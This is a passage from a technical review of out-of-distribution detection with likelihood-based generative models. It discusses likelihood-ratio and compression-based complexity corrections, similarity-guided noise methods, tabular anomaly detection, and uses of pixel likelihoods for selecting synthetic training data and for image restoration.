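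Ren and colleagues treat each input as a background part and a meaningful part, and assume that the two are independent. They then train a second model with the same design on damaged copies of the training data, in which they replace a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys larger patterns but keeps the general statistics. With q for the ordinary model and q₀ for the background model, the score is:

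log q(x) − log q₀(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and a low score indicates an unfamiliar input. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For the bacteria it rose to 75.5%, the highest of the methods tested. But Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage by testing on other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, so the method depends on some knowledge of what anomalies look like.

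A ratio also avoids the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates leaves it the same.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the background model with one trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. Subtracting its log-likelihood from that of a CIFAR-10 Glow raised the AUROC against SVHN from 8.8% to 93.9%. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUROC rose only from 51.7% to 66.8%. The two models need the same design. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired Glow with a PixelCNN++ background model, the AUROC against SVHN was 16.6%, because PixelCNN++ improves on Glow's likelihoods much more for CIFAR photographs than for SVHN's house numbers.

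Keeping only the contribution of Glow's last scale, which mostly encodes the shapes of objects, gave an AUROC of 92.9% against SVHN without a second model. For CIFAR-100, the biggest improvement came from using Tiny Images as negative examples during training, which brought it to about 85%.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) also examine the parts that make up the total likelihood, in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from sums and products, so each node gives an exact likelihood for some subset of the variables. Comparing the average likelihoods at many nodes detected unfamiliar batches of digits and tabular data better than the total likelihood did, and also showed which variables had changed.

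### Using file size as the second model

A general-purpose image compressor can take the place of the background model, with no extra training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, define the score:

S(x) = −log₂ q(x)/d − L(x)

The first term is the model's code length in bits per dimension, and L(x) is the size of the compressed file in the same unit. Since code lengths correspond to probabilities, S is also a log-likelihood ratio with the sign reversed. A high S marks an image as unfamiliar because the trained model encodes it badly for its complexity.

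The example below uses the averages Nalisnick and colleagues reported for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The compressor's 4.14 bits for a photograph is the FLIF image format's average on CIFAR-10, and the compressor's other lengths are assumed for illustration.

| Image | Glow's code length | Compressor's code length | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| House number | 2.39 | 2.70 | −0.31 |
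| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.14 | −0.68 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.00 | 7.77 |

Glow's code length alone ranks the simple house number ahead of the complex photograph. S reverses this order because Glow's code is shorter than the compressor's by 0.68 bits for the photograph but by only 0.31 for the house number. S is positive for both the simplest and the most complex image in the table, because the compressor encodes them in fewer bits than Glow does. Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible cut-off, but here it would fail to flag the house number.

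Their evidence for the correction comes from 12 datasets, ranging from single-colour images to random pixels. The correlation between PNG file size and log-likelihood was −0.94 with Glow and −0.96 with PixelCNN++ for models trained on CIFAR-10, and −0.77 with both for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. The extreme datasets make the pooled correlation stronger than it would be among ordinary photographs. Stronger evidence is that PNG size alone, when used to detect SVHN images, had an AUROC of 7.7%, almost the same as Glow's 8.3%.

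These are the AUROC figures for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor:

| Tested against | Glow likelihood | Glow S | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PixelCNN++ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

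The last row should be close to 50%. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the familiar ones. By Glow's score, these are more familiar than new photographs from the same source, so some of the 73.6% against CIFAR-100 probably reflects memorization of the training set. With PNG as the compressor, Schirrmeister and colleagues got 57.3% against CIFAR-100 and 75.4% against SVHN.

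The results depend heavily on the compressor. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Serrà and colleagues report 78.7% with PNG, 95.0% with FLIF and 97.4% with JPEG2000. (Another of their tables lists 95.0% for PNG, but that whole column matches the FLIF results, so it is probably mislabelled.) For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, they report 99.7% with FLIF but only 49.3% with JPEG2000.

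The entropy identity explains both the success and the sensitivity. If r is the distribution of the incoming images and c is the compressor's implied distribution, then:

average S on r = [KL(r ‖ q) − KL(r ‖ c)]/d

The entropy of r cancels, so simple datasets no longer get an automatic advantage. But the result still depends on how poorly the compressor suits the images. PNG needs 1.73 bits per dimension more than FLIF for CIFAR-10 photographs, and all of those extra bits make the photographs look more familiar. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that, for a Glow trained on house numbers, the PNG correction lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs from 98.3% with raw likelihood to 74.4%.

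Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, retested both kinds of correction with a newer flow, ResFlow:

| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 80.0% | 44.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.9% | 34.1% | 8.7% |

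The corrections help when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, but can make a working detector fail when the unfamiliar images are more complex. Someone deploying a detector usually doesn't know which kind to expect.

Lu and colleagues object that this kind of correction doesn't remove the preference for simple images. They corrected Glow's score with JPEG file size and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. The new ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and at 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s ranking.

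The correlation of 0.96 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no formula for the correction. It defines "JPEG complexity" as the negative of the file length, so that larger values mean simpler images, and labels the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". Adding that quantity to the log-likelihood would reward simplicity twice, whereas the correction of Serrà and colleagues offsets the likelihood's preference for simple images. If the label is literal, we should expect a correlation this high, and it doesn't count against the original method. The paper's broader point still holds, that a score can separate two datasets without removing the preference for simple images within each.

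*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends this approach to diffusion models. It finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of their likelihood bound that come from low noise levels, and then applies a complexity-corrected ratio. Its results were comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

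Kim and Yoon change the image instead of the score. They first added random noise only to the house-number images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.6 pixel-value steps, the AUROC was close to 100%, because the house-number images were no longer simple.

A real detector can't know in advance which images to spoil, so Kim and Yoon let a second network decide. They take ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store its embeddings of all the training images. For each new image, they find the highest cosine similarity λ between its embedding and a stored one, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. They then add noise with standard deviation:

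α · (1 − λ)

The paper sets α = 0.4, so an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, or about 5 pixel levels, and one with a similarity of 0.75 gets 0.1, or about 25 levels. The flow then scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood marks it as unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 2.6% to 99.2%.

Kim and Yoon then gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and the AUROC was 99.4% with α = 0.1. Using the similarity λ as the score, without the flow, gave 99.5%. Across ten pairs of datasets, similarity alone did at least as well as the noise-only version every time, and at least as well as the full method on nine.

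The likelihood of pure noise depends almost entirely on the noise level, which depends only on λ, and this explains the noise-only result. The flow turns the similarity into noise and back into a number, so all the information that detects the house numbers comes from ResNet-152 and its stored embeddings. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat similarity alone. They conclude that entropy largely governs the likelihoods of flows, and the experiment supports this, since the likelihoods varied systematically even though the inputs contained only noise.

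The flow does seem to contribute in one of their tests. They drew similarity values at random so that similarity alone would have an AUROC of about 76%, and used a flow trained on SVHN. Against CIFAR-10, the combined method reached 81.6%. But the same flow's raw likelihood reaches 99.7% on this pair, so adding noise according to a poor similarity measure made a nearly perfect detector much worse. The results on altered MNIST digits are better evidence, because the method matched or beat similarity alone for alterations that substantially change an image's entropy.

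### Tables of numbers

On ordinary tabular data, plain likelihood rarely needs correction. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods on 47 tabular datasets, training each method on half of the normal rows and testing it on the other half together with all the anomalies. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, at 85.75%, and the next best method had 83.63%. The flow came first or second on 40% of the datasets. Its AUROC fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing, only on a yeast dataset, where 8 of the 13 other methods also scored below 50%. The typicality test did worse overall than plain likelihood.

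Kim and colleagues chose one setting for each method by its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the averages are probably a little too high. This shouldn't favour the flow in particular, since they chose every method's setting this way.

Their first explanation is the number of dimensions. Suppose each column of a table gives anomalies an average log-likelihood advantage of 0.1 nats over normal rows, with a standard deviation of 1, and the columns are independent. Over d columns, the average advantage is 0.1d, but the standard deviation is only √d. With 20 columns, a normal row still has a higher likelihood than an anomaly 33% of the time. With 3,072 columns, this happens less than once in ten million comparisons. A bias that would hardly matter in a small table therefore reverses the ranking almost completely in an image.

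High dimension only magnifies existing differences, including those that produce correct rankings. Reducing images from 1,024 components to 30 weakened the reversal for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered the AUROC of a flow trained on SVHN from 99.2% to 85.2%.

The second explanation is correlation between features. A table may have columns for age, blood pressure and postcode, which predict one another much less well than neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues use the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions each dataset varies in, then divide that number by the number of features. The result is at most 2% for the four image datasets they list, compared with 39% to 81% for four tabular ones.

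They add that 82% of the 28 tabular datasets where the flow didn't come first or second had a ratio below 0.5. This is weak evidence without the corresponding figure for the other 19 datasets. The tables also differ from the images in more than dimension and correlation, because their anomalies come from the same dataset as the normal rows, whereas house numbers and animal photographs come from different datasets. Likelihood can also do badly outside images, as it did on Ren and colleagues' DNA fragments, which have 250 letters each and a strong background statistic.

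### Choosing synthetic training images

Pixel likelihoods can be useful for some purposes even though they favor simple images. For example, researchers often train vision networks on synthetic images from formulas, simulations or generative models, and likelihoods may help them choose which collections to use. *Shaping Useful Noise* (Choi, Torralba and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a good collection should have the same spread of likelihoods as real photographs, from high for plain scenes to low for dense textures.

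They estimate the densities of real and synthetic images with the ImageNet model of Guth and colleagues. Each synthetic image's rank is the share of real photographs with a higher density, from 0 to 1. If the synthetic images' densities are distributed like those of the real ones, their ranks are spread evenly over that range. The mismatch is the average distance the ranks would have to move to become even, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.5. Gaussian noise has a mismatch of 0.5, because practically every photograph has a higher density. The measure uses only ranks, so the implausibly high densities of very plain photographs don't affect it, provided their order is right.

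For each of nine synthetic collections, they trained a vision network without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs to recognise ImageNet photographs. This is called a linear probe. A smaller mismatch went with a higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.87:

| Synthetic images | Mismatch | ImageNet linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.500 | 20.3% |
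| Fractals | 0.426 | 23.9% |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.309 | 24.7% |
| BigGAN | 0.112 | 28.4% |
| Diffusion model, medium guidance | 0.088 | 29.2% |

Replacing the density model with a flow changed the correlation only to −0.85. But nine collections are very few, and some are obviously bad. FID, the usual measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, predicted the accuracy of a left-out collection almost as well, with an average error of 0.91 percentage points compared with 0.82. Excluding the three noise-like collections widened the gap, to 1.66 compared with 0.99, but left only six collections.

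A second experiment with 14 older collections gave much weaker results. The overall correlation was −0.26 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and −0.15 with accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs. The correlation with linear-probe accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is also about −0.26. Correlations were stronger within families of similar collections, at −0.80 for linear-probe accuracy in three of them, but each of those families has only four collections.

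Choi, Torralba and colleagues also used the measure to select images from a common pool of generated pictures. Selecting uniformly across the generators effectively covered an estimated 116 ImageNet classes, keeping the images with the highest likelihood covered 83, and matching the spread of real photographs covered 128. Keeping the most probable images gave the lowest coverage, as the experiments with simple images would suggest. They didn't train a network on any of the three selections, so it remains unknown whether the matched one would produce a better network.

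### Restoring and compressing photographs

Image restoration means recovering a photograph from a damaged version, for example one with a blur or a hole. If x is a candidate photograph and y the damaged image, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(x given y) = log p(x) + log p(y given x) − log p(y)

The first term, the pixel likelihood, favours smooth candidates, while the second keeps them consistent with the damaged image. In Zilberstein and colleagues' portrait experiment, RED-Diff, an established method that searches for highly probable images, filled the hole with smooth content and gave an unusually high p(x). Another established method, DPS, gave fillings with a low p(x). Both scored poorly on the full formula, while samples from the team's own model scored only slightly below the original photograph. A good restoration should therefore have about the same density as a real portrait, not the highest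 density available.

A sampler can also use a density to accept or reject each small change it proposes to an image, with a probability that depends on the density before and after the change. Eight such steps reduced the perceptual distance to the original slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089, while steps without this test gave no improvement.

The same model can be used to estimate how an image was damaged. Zilberstein and colleagues hid a square of unknown size under noise of unknown strength, calculated log p(y) for each possible size and strength, and chose the combination with the highest value. The estimates were accurate. All the combinations are compared on the same image, so the image's simplicity doesn't favor any of them. The method needs densities that are comparable across noise levels, and a model trained only on the image slope failed.

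Lossless compression uses the likelihood as it is, and it helps there that a model trained on animals and vehicles also compresses images of house numbers into small files. Training on broader data also makes little difference to file size. The Glow trained on Tiny Images compresses CIFAR-10 photographs almost as well as one trained on CIFAR-10. A compressor needs a probability for each piece of the image, not only a density for the whole, because the receiver has to rebuild the image piece by piece. PixelCNN++ supplies these probabilities directly, but an energy model doesn't.
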